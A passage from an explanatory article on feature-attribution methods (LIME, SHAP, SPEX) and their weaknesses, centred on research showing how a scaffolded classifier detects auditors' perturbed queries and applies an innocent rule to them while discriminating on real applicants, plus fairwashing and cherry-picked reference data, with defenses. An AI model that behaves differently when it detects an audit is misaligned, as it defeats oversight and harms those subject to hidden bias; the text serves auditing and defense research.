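| Short summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| News summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| News summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in every row, but by a large margin only for DistilBart, the smallest model. Deleting one feature at a time did nearly as well as C-LIME for DistilBart and Flan-T5-Large, with much less computation. All three models are small or old by current standards.

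The evidence for TokenSHAP is weaker. It scores a token by the average similarity of the answers when the token is present minus the average when it is absent. To compute these averages, it uses one deletion per token plus a random sample of other subsets. Despite the method's name, this score isn't a Shapley value, even if the method queries every subset. For the "food" rule above, it would give 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 before rescaling.

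To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether those words got lower scores than the real ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.017 for scores assigned at random. Random scores should produce no gap on average, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap could be due to chance or to the design of the test. They didn't test whether the scores predict the effect of removing text, and they acknowledge that scores can vary between runs.

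### Words that work together

In "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" are favourable only as a pair. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods with one score per word miss this and give each of the two words a positive score. SPEX adds terms for combinations of words. The sign of each term depends on whether an odd or even number of its words remain in the text.

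In the two-feature model used earlier, LIME's surrogate missed each of the four outputs by 0.125. Adding a term for the pair, equal to +0.125 when both features are present or both are absent and −0.125 when only one is present, removes all four errors.

A long text has too many combinations of features to test them all. SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter and identifies them by choosing its deletions with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal. Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as R² on 10,000 random deletions per text, using film reviews and two sets of questions. On long texts, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that give each feature a single score. It can fail if many combinations matter, and it needs about 20,000 queries for a text with 100 features.

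Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of queries by a factor of about ten with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large combination of words matters, smaller combinations of the same words usually matter too. Boosted trees are good at learning this pattern, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs and extracts the important combinations from the trees. For $n$ features, they used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ queries, or 173 to 691 for 20 sentences.

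On 1,000 new deletions per text, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a Lasso surrogate without feature combinations. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of queries grew, while Lasso stopped. Deleting the features ProxySPEX ranked highest also changed the output more than deleting those Lasso ranked highest. In the same experiments, with these smaller numbers of queries, SPEX found more influential features than Lasso only on the film reviews.

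Butler and colleagues also mention that SHAP can have an R² below zero on such tests. This is a weakness if someone wants to predict the effect of deleting half the text, although SHAP's surrogate only has to be exact for the full text and an empty one.

The gain in fidelity makes the explanation harder to read. ProxySPEX needs about 200 terms to keep its accuracy, and Kang and colleagues admit that going through combinations by hand can be slow. They also found that SPEX did better than rival methods at recovering the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for an answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the annotators produced a flat list, while SPEX produces combinations. A match also doesn't prove that the model used those sentences, since it may have learned the answer during training.

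### What happens between input and output

An attribution over input text describes how the output depends on the input, not the steps of computation in between. One model might process "never fails" as a stock phrase of praise, while another might compute its meaning by cancelling the two negatives. If both gave the same output after every possible deletion, LIME, SHAP and SPEX would explain them identically.

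Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem, a moral puzzle, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. The attribution is consistent with that, but it shows only that these words together push the model towards the wrong answer. Finding out whether the model is recalling the familiar puzzle or misreading the trolley's direction would require examining its internal workings.

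Butler and colleagues see their method as a step before studying those workings, because it identifies the inputs such a study should try to account for. They also applied it inside Llama-3.1-8B by switching off attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, instead of deleting words. This identified combinations of heads that affect the model's answers, but not what each head computes.

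## How a biased classifier can produce innocent explanations

LIME and SHAP work from a model's outputs on altered inputs, many of which no real applicant would submit. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rule of Thumb* that this approach assumes the model responds to altered inputs in the same way as to real ones. Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier did respond in the same way, so masking the snow exposed its reliance on snow. A company that wants to hide discrimination can build a model that treats real and altered inputs differently.

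### Two models that agree on every real record

Suppose a model has two features, and real records contain only the combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1). Model A outputs the value of feature 1, and model B outputs the value of feature 2.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Occurs in real data | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 |
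| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |

Every real person gets the same decision from both models, so no test on real records can tell them apart. But SHAP gives them opposite explanations. To explain (1, 1) with (0, 0) as the reference record, marginal SHAP also runs the model on the two impossible rows. Model A's output rises from 0 to 1 when feature 1 changes from 0 to 1 and stays the same when feature 2 does, whichever changes first. Feature 1 therefore gets an attribution of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. For model B, the attributions are reversed. Anyone who can choose the model's outputs on the two impossible rows can therefore choose the explanation without changing any real decision.

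If feature 1 is race and feature 2 is a postcode that reveals it, as in the earlier redlining example, a lender could replace model A with model B and still refuse the same people. The attribution for race would fall from 1 to 0.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show that the same substitution is possible whenever the other features together determine the sensitive one. They tried something similar with a neural network that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. A second version, trained to avoid relying on sex, made the same prediction as the first for 98.5% of the data. The overall marginal SHAP value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional version of SHAP explained both networks similarly. The 98.5% agreement is less striking than it looks, because it would also occur if sex had only ever affected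 a few predictions.

Off-data inputs can distort an explanation even when nobody intends it. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to answer "dog" when a picture contains many random black pixels. If SHAP blacks out pixels to represent missing features, its explanation for a picture of a dog will partly reflect this tendency.

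To measure how often this happens, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 records whose 20 features normally all moved together. In 1% of the records, the first five features broke the pattern. A detector identified these outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation should have ranked those five features highest. Marginal SHAP failed to do so a quarter of the time when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds of the time when it had the most. It failed because combining values from two normal records can create an outlier, so SHAP was partly explaining anomalies it had produced itself. Conditional SHAP made far fewer mistakes.

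### A classifier with two rules

Slack and colleagues asked what a company could achieve by exploiting this weakness. In their scenario, the company wants to use a biased classifier for credit, bail or parole decisions. Regulators and customers can query the classifier and run LIME or SHAP on it, and they won't approve it if they detect the bias. They run the explanation software honestly, on the same classifier that the company will use.

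The company therefore gives them a scaffolded classifier, which predicts whether each input is a real record or a perturbation. It applies a biased rule to inputs it classifies as real and an innocent rule to the rest. LIME and SHAP query it almost entirely with perturbations, so their explanations mostly describe the innocent rule.

The guess is feasible because the perturbations ignore the relationships between features. Slack and colleagues compressed real records and LIME's perturbations of them into two dimensions and plotted them together. Even in two dimensions, the perturbations were distributed very differently from the real records.

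In Model B, a postcode that carried the same information as race masked the model's use of race. A scaffolded classifier's innocent rule can instead use a feature unrelated to race. The explanation then gives a reason that played no part in the decision about the real person.

### The three datasets

| Dataset | Records | What the labels record | Sensitive feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida | high or low risk of reoffending | race (51.4% African-American) |
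| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | violent crime above or below the median | percentage of white residents |
| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | good or bad customer | gender (69% male) |

ProPublica collected the COMPAS data for its investigation of the score. The records include each defendant's criminal history, time in jail, COMPAS score and demographic details. Communities and Crime describes whole communities, including the make-up of their police forces and their residents' age, education and citizenship. The white share of the population ranges from under 3% to over 99%.

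The biased rule used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in German Credit. For COMPAS, it output 1 for every African-American defendant and 0 for everyone else.

For the innocent rule, Slack and colleagues added one or two invented features, uncorrelated with race, to the first two datasets. For German Credit, the rule used an existing column, the loan rate as a percentage of income.

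### What LIME and SHAP found

LIME and SHAP both correctly identified the sensitive feature when applied to the biased rule alone. Slack and colleagues then tested the scaffolded classifiers on the tenth of each dataset that they hadn't used to build them.

| Result | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME ranks the innocent feature first | 100% | 100% | 91% |
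| SHAP no longer ranks the sensitive feature first | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| The same, with two innocent features | 67% | 71% | – |
| Real decisions match the biased rule, LIME version | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Real decisions match the biased rule, SHAP version | 91% | 75% | 80% |

LIME almost completely failed to detect the bias. For one COMPAS defendant, race had a coefficient of −0.42 under the biased rule alone. With the scaffolding in place, race's coefficient was zero and the invented feature's was 0.42. Across the test records, race and gender ranked second or third only about as often as features that neither rule used. When there were two invented features, they ranked first and second for nearly every record.

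Adjusting LIME wouldn't have helped the regulator. On COMPAS, Slack and colleagues tried kernel widths from a fifth of the default to about a quarter above it, as well as a different distance measure, and the disguise worked equally well each time. They ran LIME with binning turned off, so the percentages don't show exactly how often the default version would fail. But binned perturbations also ignore correlations between features, so the default version should have the same weakness.

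The attack worked less well on SHAP than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction claims that neither LIME nor SHAP flagged the sensitive feature as important for any test record. But in SHAP's explanations, race still came first for 16% of COMPAS defendants with one innocent feature, and for 33% with two. A regulator who read ten randomly chosen explanations would have about an 83% chance of seeing race ranked first at least once with one innocent feature, and about a 98% chance with two. Communities and Crime, with one innocent feature, was the only case in which race never came first.

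### Why SHAP was harder to fool

Slack and colleagues explain the difference by completeness, which requires SHAP's attributions to add up to a total set by the model's prediction. The biased rule makes that prediction for the real person, so it determines the total even if the innocent rule handles every perturbation.

Suppose a defendant's record differs from a single reference record in race and nine other features. The biased rule outputs 1 for the defendant and 0 for the reference record, so the attributions must add up to 1. The classifier classifies every mixture of the two records as a perturbation and applies the innocent rule to it, which outputs the value of an invented feature.

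If the invented feature is 1 for the defendant and 0 in the reference record, the output changes from 0 to 1 exactly when that feature takes the defendant's value. The feature gets the whole attribution of 1 and race gets 0, so the explanation completely hides the classifier's use of race.

If the invented feature is 0 in both records, every mixture gives an output of 0. The output changes to 1 only when the last of the ten differing features completes the defendant's real record. Each of the ten is last equally often, so each gets an attribution of 0.1. Race now ties for first with nine other features, and in practice small differences would decide which of them ranked highest.

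LIME has no such constraint, so the biased decision has almost no effect on its coefficients.

The example also suggests why the disguise was less effective against SHAP when it used two innocent features. The innocent rule then depended on both features together, so SHAP split the credit between them, and a smaller attribution was enough to rank race above them. Completeness still gives only limited protection. If race and nine other features each had an attribution of 0.1, a regulator couldn't tell from the explanation that race alone had decided the case.

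### How much bias remained

Hiding the bias from SHAP also made the classifiers less biased. On real records, the classifiers built to fool LIME always made the same decision as the biased rule, but those built to fool SHAP did so only 75% to 91% of the time.

This is probably because SHAP's perturbations are harder to recognise. They combine some of a person's real values with values from the reference data, and some look like ordinary records. A classifier that tries to detect them will sometimes mistake a real person's record for a perturbation and apply the innocent rule.

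An innocent rule unrelated to race would agree with the biased rule about half the time by chance. The 25% of decisions that differed on Communities and Crime therefore suggest that the innocent rule decided about half of the real cases. For those communities, an explanation that named the innocent feature was correct, so the 100% success rate probably includes some correct explanations. The same calculation for COMPAS suggests that the innocent rule decided about 18% of cases.

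Even so, much of the discrimination remained. The original rule gave an output of 1 to everyone in one group and nobody in the other. If the 25% of decisions that changed were spread evenly across both groups, 75% of one group and 25% of the other would get an output of 1. Anyone who compared the decisions for the two groups would notice a gap that large.

How well the classifier hides its bias depends on how accurately it recognises perturbations. Slack and colleagues varied this accuracy on COMPAS and found that LIME kept identifying race until the accuracy was fairly high, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at a lower accuracy but got worse gradually, and hiding race from it completely required very high accuracy.

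### Fairwashing

People often call this kind of deception fairwashing. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Fairwashing* and defined it as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". They assumed that a company facing complaints would supply the explanation itself, and showed that, without changing the black box, it could search for a readable surrogate that matched most of the model's decisions but looked fairer.

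Unfairness here is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. On census data, a random forest that predicted income had a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The chosen surrogate, a short list of rules, agreed with 90.8% of the forest's decisions but had a gap of only 0.058. Gender ranked second among the features by influence in the forest, but last in the surrogate.

On ProPublica's data, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.08, but the surrogate matched only 74.8% of the forest's decisions. A complainant who checked the surrogate against the real decisions would find that it got about one in four wrong.

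Explaining a single refusal was much easier. For each of the 2,634 rejected women they examined in the census data, Aïvodji and colleagues found a list of rules that gave the same decision and showed no gap among similar people. The surrogate only had to match one decision, but a rejected applicant usually sees only one explanation.

The 2019 surrogates matched the forest slightly less well for people outside the group that had complained. But a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that such surrogates could also be used to justify later decisions about other people and could carry over to other black boxes.

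A regulator could avoid this form of fairwashing by ignoring the company's surrogate and running LIME independently. A scaffolded classifier would still fool the regulator, because the deception is built into the model. A company can also influence correctly calculated SHAP values without changing the model, for instance through its choice of reference data.

### From the experiment to real lenders

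Slack and colleagues' biased rules were artificial. No lender would decide by gender alone, because it barely predicts who repays. A realistic biased model would combine gender with income, credit history and other legitimate features. Slack and colleagues say their approach works for any biased classifier, but they tested it only on these extreme rules. A smaller bias might be easier to hide, since there would be less to remove from the explanation, but the experiments don't establish that.

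The company also had full control of the model and had to build the deception in deliberately. Anyone who could read the code would find two rules and a component that chose between them. The experiment is therefore most relevant to auditors who can only query the model and don't trust the company. It gives a team debugging its own model little reason to worry about sabotage, although off-data inputs can still mislead that team by accident.

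The company would also need to know which explanation method the auditor planned to use. On COMPAS, classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An auditor who ran both would probably get conflicting explanations. But LIME and SHAP also often conflict on models that nobody has tampered with, so a conflict alone wouldn't prove tampering.

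Later work supports this result. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly identical results on COMPAS, obtained mostly with the original code. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) reports that altering a model's outputs can also reduce SHAP's value for a protected feature to almost zero.

Other explanation tools have similar problems. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* describes research by Xin, Hooker and Huang on hiding discrimination from partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature.

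No company is publicly known to have used a scaffolded classifier to deceive a regulator or a customer, and the evidence comes from researchers' experiments. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed more than 50 papers on attacks that manipulate explanations and fairness measures and on defenses against them, and classified the attacks by whether they change the data, the model or both. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that a company could blame a refusal on insufficient income when income had no effect, but this is a hypothetical example. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still counts the vulnerability to deliberate manipulation among the most significant findings in its field.

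The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that companies don't disguise biased models this way. A regulator who was fooled would have nothing to report, and few outsiders have enough access to a lender's model to detect the disguise.

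## How reference data and feature encoding change an explanation

Building a scaffolded classifier means adding a second rule to the model, but SHAP values can also change while the model stays the same. They depend on the reference data and on how each feature is represented, and anyone who runs SHAP has to choose both. Even for an honest analyst, often no option is obviously right.

### One prediction, several comparisons

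Suppose a model multiplies two features, and both are 1 in the input being explained, so the output is 1. The SHAP values depend on the reference record.

| Reference record | Output for that record | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With (0, 0) as the reference record, the output rises only once both features are 1, so they share the credit. With (1, 0), feature 1 is already 1, so feature 2 gets all the credit. Both results correctly explain why the output is higher than it is for the chosen reference record. The attributions add up to 1 in both cases, so checking completeness wouldn't reveal which record the analyst had used.

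Reference data usually contain many records. Merrick and Taly (2019), in an unrelated paper also called *The Explanation Game*, proved that marginal SHAP values against a set of records are the average of the values against each record separately, so the mix of records affects the result. In one of their examples, a hiring model accepts only men who are good lifters, so it multiplies two features in the same way. In the reference data, 10% of applicants are women who aren't good lifters, 40% are men who aren't, and 50% are men who are. For an accepted man, being male gets 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45. The model would reject any woman, but sex gets only a tenth of the credit because most of the reference applicants are men too. If the reference data contained only the women, each feature would get 0.5.

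Averaging attributions over the reference records can also hide a feature that matters a lot. One model predicted 210 bike rentals for a particular hour, and the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, because positive and negative values mostly cancelled out. But when the prediction was compared with each reference record separately, the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons.

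### Which applicants to compare with

Merrick and Taly think the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference data to fit the question. Their example is a high-income borrower whom a model trained on Lending Club loans rejected after predicting a default risk of 0.28. The table shows four of the model's five features.

| Compared with | Average risk | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
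| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The model accepted only 15% of applications, so comparing a rejected applicant with all applicants mostly means comparing them with other people it rejected. A rejected applicant is more likely to want a comparison with accepted applicants. A lender that used all applicants as the reference could leave the credit score off its list of reasons even if it calculated everything correctly.

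Changing the reference data can also reverse the sign of an attribution. In *Do not explain without context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) explained a credit model's prediction for a customer who had defaulted. Monthly income was the most important feature when they compared the customer with all applicants or with people who had repaid. When they compared the customer with other defaulters, late payments and the use of existing credit became more important, and the attribution for credit use changed sign. They also explained a model's estimate of a goalkeeper's market value. His reflexes score of 82 had a positive attribution when they compared him with all footballers, a smaller positive one with all goalkeepers, and a negative one with the most valuable goalkeepers. The last comparison is the most useful to a goalkeeper who wants to know what to improve.

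*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) proposes using real records whose predictions are close to the model's average, or to a decision threshold if that suits the question better. For the refused applicant with a 70% predicted risk, reference records near the 25% cut-off would give attributions that add up to about 45 percentage points, the gap that led to the refusal. Records near the threshold seem a sensible choice for loan decisions, but Hentschel tested only the average-prediction version, and only on a synthetic function and images of digits. The method also doesn't prevent off-data inputs.

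Sarpong and Commey count dependence on the reference data as a failure only if the researcher doesn't state which data they used or claims that the result is the only correct one. That rule is reasonable for researchers, but it does little to help an applicant who never sees the reference data. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* that nobody can usefully interpret the values without access to that data.

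*RelShap* (2026), by contrast, says the choice of reference data has a negligible effect if those data have the same distribution as the training data. That may be true for a choice between the training records and the full dataset, but the claim doesn't apply to the Lending Club example, where accepted applicants differ from the rest by design.

### Grouping ages and merging racial categories

Analysts also have to decide how to encode each feature, such as whether to give age in years or in ranges, and race in eight categories or two. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested how such choices affect SHAP, using two sets of 2018 census survey records from Virginia. For the first set, a boosted-tree model built with XGBoost used eight features to predict whether each of 46,144 people earned more than $50,000. For the second,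 the same type of model used 16 features to predict whether each of 25,524 people had public health insurance. The researchers grouped ages into ranges of equal width or ranges with equal numbers of people, and merged racial categories in several ways, such as into white people and everyone else.

In their opening example, age was the most important feature for one person in the income data, with a weight of 0.99. They then grouped age into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each person's age with the median of its range. The weight fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place, although the model and its decision hadn't changed. (Another passage in the paper gives the original weight as −0.59, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.)

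Across the income data, grouping moved age by up to 20 places in the ranking. There are only eight features, so the ranking must count each category of a feature separately. Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each encoding in these broader tests, so the changes partly reflect differences between models.

The paper describes a second set of experiments as keeping the model fixed. On the insurance data, merging white and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. But in the paper's formal description, the model is trained on the regrouped feature, so it isn't clear that the model stayed fixed for this result.

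### Error or a different question?

Suppose each extra year of age lowers the predicted risk by 0.01. An applicant is 20, and the five people in the reference data are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Their average age is 40, so age gets an attribution of +0.20.

If the analyst groups the ages into two ranges and replaces each age with the average for its range, everyone aged 20 to 40 counts as 30 and the other two people count as 55. The reference average is still 40, but the 20-year-old applicant now counts as 30. Age therefore gets only +0.10, which is correct for a 30-year-old, and the predicted risk also falls by 0.10.

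Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, proved in general that KernelSHAP gives exactly the same result whether an analyst groups a feature before passing it to an unchanged model or explains the person's grouped data against grouped reference data.

The smaller attribution, +0.10, is therefore correct if the lender's model receives age ranges when it makes real decisions. If the model receives exact ages instead, +0.10 explains a prediction that the applicant never got, and the lender shouldn't present it as a reason for the refusal.

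An auditor can catch some of these errors by checking whether the attributions add up to the original decision. When Hwang and colleagues chose two age ranges to make age look unimportant in the income data, the explanations passed this check for 88.6% of people and pointed to the opposite decision for the rest. With seven ranges, 94.6% passed. A stricter check would compare the total with the exact predicted risk. This would catch the 0.10 gap in the example above even if the decision stayed the same.

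Merging racial categories changes the question more seriously. When white and Black people share a category, a value near zero means that being in that category rather than the one for Asian and other people made little difference to the model's output. It can't show whether the model treats white and Black applicants differently, which is probably what the auditor wanted to know.

Patel's experiment suggests that grouping usually affects rankings less than it did in the 2025 example. Patel trained a random forest on US census data and explained its predictions for 120 people, grouping age into three, five or ten ranges by two methods. In all six groupings, the SHAP value for age changed by more than the noise between runs. Depending on the grouping, the change exceeded the 95th percentile of the noise for 45% to 94% of people, even though their predicted class stayed the same. But the rankings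 barely changed, and the top three features typically stayed the same. Patel treated each categorical feature as one column, which may partly explain why the rankings shifted less than in the 2025 example.

LIME's coefficient for age changed by more than its noise in only two of the six cases. This is weak evidence in LIME's favor, because its results were also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs. Patel had to turn off LIME's default binning for the comparison.

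### When the company supplies the records

In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) studied what could happen if an interested party selected the reference data. In their scenario, an auditor already knows that a model gives two groups different average outcomes, and uses SHAP to find out how much of the gap comes directly from a sensitive feature such as race. The attribution explains the gap between groups, not one person's decision. For privacy reasons, the company gives the auditor only a sample of its records. The auditor can run the model on this sample and also has the model's outputs for the full dataset.

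The company could cut the sensitive feature's attribution by choosing which records to supply. The median cut was about 90% on the COMPAS data and a Portuguese bank's marketing data. It was about 50% on census data and on Communities and Crime, although one attempt there also reached 90%. The researchers made 46 attempts on neural networks, random forests and boosted trees, with samples of 200 records.

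The auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect the selection, but they did catch an earlier form of tampering that altered the records and could make them unrealistic. The results apply only to marginal SHAP, and the main experiments tested hiding one sensitive feature at a time.

The auditor could reproduce the company's figures by running the standard SHAP software on the supplied records. This would confirm the calculation but wouldn't show how the company chose the records. A cryptographic proof that the company ran SHAP correctly wouldn't show that either, unless it also covered the choice of records.

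The statistical tests had a different weakness, because they compared only the model's outputs for the sample with its outputs for the full data. In the multiplication example, the reference records (0, 0) and (1, 0) both have an output of 0, so no test on outputs could distinguish them. But feature 1 gets an attribution of 0.5 when the reference is (0, 0) and 0 when it is (1, 0).

### What an auditor should control

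The auditor should draw the sample. In Laberge and colleagues' scenario, this wouldn't require the company to disclose more records. The auditor already has a list of outputs for the full dataset. They could pick entries at random, ask for the matching records and run the model on each to check that it gives the listed output. The auditor would still have to trust that the list is complete and the records are genuine.

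The sample also has to be large enough. Merrick and Taly calculate a 95% confidence interval for each attribution as

$$\bar\phi \pm \frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average attribution over $N$ randomly drawn reference records, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the attributions against the individual records. With 100 records, the interval for the hour in the bike-rental prediction ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set, it ran from 0.0 to 5.1.

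Background samples of 100 records are common. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) notes that SHAP's documentation suggests 100 random records, and found that both SHAP values and feature rankings fluctuated when samples were small. Laberge and colleagues report that some of the software's explainers draw 100 records at random even when the user supplies more, so an auditor should check how many the calculation used.

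*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from German Credit in which two runs for the same applicant and model, with 100 randomly sampled reference records, had no top-three features in common. Some of the difference may have come from the software's choice of feature subsets, which may also have varied. Replacing the random sample with a summary of typical records made repeated runs agree better, but the explanations could differ sharply from those based on all the training data. Similarly, if the company selects the reference records, using more of them only makes the result more precise for the comparison the company chose.

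Finally, the auditor should ask for side-by-side explanations that use different encodings. One should use exactly what the model receives when it makes decisions, and the others should use finer or coarser age ranges or racial categories. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover such data-preparation choices, and Woźnica and colleagues advise checking explanations on several datasets. If the model receives only merged racial categories, SHAP can't separate them, so the auditor needs the original categories from the company's records to compare the decisions for white and Black applicants directly.

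## Detecting and preventing misleading explanations

A scaffolded classifier can hide its bias only if it can distinguish an auditor's queries from real applications. Changing the explainer's settings doesn't prevent it from doing so. Slack and colleagues built their classifiers on the assumption that SHAP would use ten typical records as reference data. The classifiers hid their bias just as well when SHAP used five or 15, and even better with a reference record of all zeros. Extra perturbations and narrow Bayesian intervals don't help either, because the classifier applies its innocent rule to the extra queries too.

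### Making the queries look real

Suppose real records contain only the combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often, and the explainer draws each feature separately. Half of its perturbations are then (1, 0) or (0, 1), which the company can recognise with certainty. The other half look exactly like real records. If half of all inputs are perturbations, the best possible detector is right 75% of the time. In general, its accuracy is

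$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z \lvert p(z) - q(z) \rvert$$

where $p(z)$ is the share of real records equal to $z$ and $q(z)$ is the share of perturbations equal to $z$. Here $\delta$ is 0.5. If the explainer drew only the combinations that occur in real data, in the same proportions, $\delta$ would be zero and the company could only guess. An auditor can test this in advance by training a detector of their own. If it is right 60% of the time, $\delta$ is at least 0.2, and the company could do at least as well.

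*Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) replaces the usual perturbations with records from generators, programs that learn the patterns in real data and produce new records with similar ones. The most effective generator, TreeEnsemble, builds random decision trees from the training data. To make a record, it follows a path down a tree, sets the value of each feature along the way, and fills in the rest from the real records at the end of the path.

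They tested this on the three datasets Slack and colleagues had used, and assumed that the company would prepare for the new method by training its detector on the same generator's output. They also tested IME, an older method that estimates each Shapley value by direct sampling, without fitting a linear model. The table gives the share of test records for which the sensitive feature ranked first. In these tests, the company had prepared for the auditor's sampling method, and its innocent rule used one feature.

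| Dataset | LIME | LIME with TreeEnsemble | SHAP | SHAP with TreeEnsemble | IME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 0% | 100% | 43% | 20% | 77% |
| German Credit | 0% | 92% | 10% | 0% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 0% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 8% |

For LIME, the generator worked almost perfectly on two datasets and not at all on the third, Communities and Crime. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja blame the structure of that dataset, which has 100 features, many of them shares that must add up to 100%. If a generated community is 70% white and 50% Asian, a detector can easily learn to recognise it as fake.

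The results for SHAP are worse than the paper's abstract suggests. When the company had prepared for ordinary perturbations, the generator raised the COMPAS figure from 43% to 93%. But when the company had prepared for the generator, SHAP exposed race less often than it did without a generator. One reason is that SHAP still mixes the generated values with the person's own, which can produce unrealistic records.

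Part of the drop is good news, though, because the company could no longer recognise real records reliably and so applied the biased rule to only 43% of them on COMPAS, down from 80%. For the others, an explanation that named the innocent feature was correct. In the LIME version, the rule decided just 14% of real cases when the company applied it only to records it was at least 70% sure were real.

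### What realistic queries cost

The generator needs training data, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think the law should require companies to provide it for sensitive models. The auditor also has to pick a good generator. A neural-network generator exposed race for only 49% of COMPAS records and never exposed gender on German Credit, again with a company that had prepared for the audit. IME avoids this choice but is slow. For a random forest on German Credit, it needed about 92,000 samples on average, or 67,000 with TreeEnsemble.

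Better sampling also changes the explanations of models that weren't built to deceive. On COMPAS, sampling with TreeEnsemble changed LIME's attributions by an average of 0.08 to 0.12 per feature, depending on the model, and SHAP's by 0.01 to 0.03. The comparison doesn't show which explanations described the models better.

A more basic problem is that realistic queries can't separate race from postcode if the two always go together in real data, so the auditor can't learn which one the model uses. Ordinary perturbations do separate them, but they produce unrealistic inputs that reveal the audit.

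### Changing the neighbourhood, the rules or the score

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, keep SHAP's reference data but give more weight to records that resemble the person. In their method, Neighbourhood SHAP, the value function is

$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f(x_S, r_{i,\bar S})}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

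where $r_{i,\bar S}$ is the replacement values from reference record $i$, $D_i$ is their distance from the person's own values, and $\sigma$ is the neighbourhood width. With a width of 1, a record at distance 1 counts about 20 times as much as one at distance 2. A 19-year-old applicant would rarely get 30 years of employment, so the mixed records that count most look more like real ones. Trying another width takes no new queries, because only the weights change.

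Ghalebikesabi and colleagues report that Neighbourhood SHAP makes attributions more robust to adversarial classifiers. It also explains a different quantity, the gap between the prediction and the average for similar people rather than the overall average. Suppose a refused applicant has a predicted risk of 0.70, and the average is 0.30 overall and 0.72 for similar applicants. The attributions add up to +0.40 with ordinary SHAP and −0.02 with Neighbourhood SHAP, which leaves almost no gap to explain even though the applicant was refused.

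A narrow neighbourhood can hide discrimination by itself. If race is coded as 0 or 1 and the width is 0.3, SHAP will almost always replace a person's race with the same race. Race then gets an attribution near zero even if it alone decides the outcome. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the attributions over a range of widths, which would reveal this. They also warn that the results vary more where there are few similar records.

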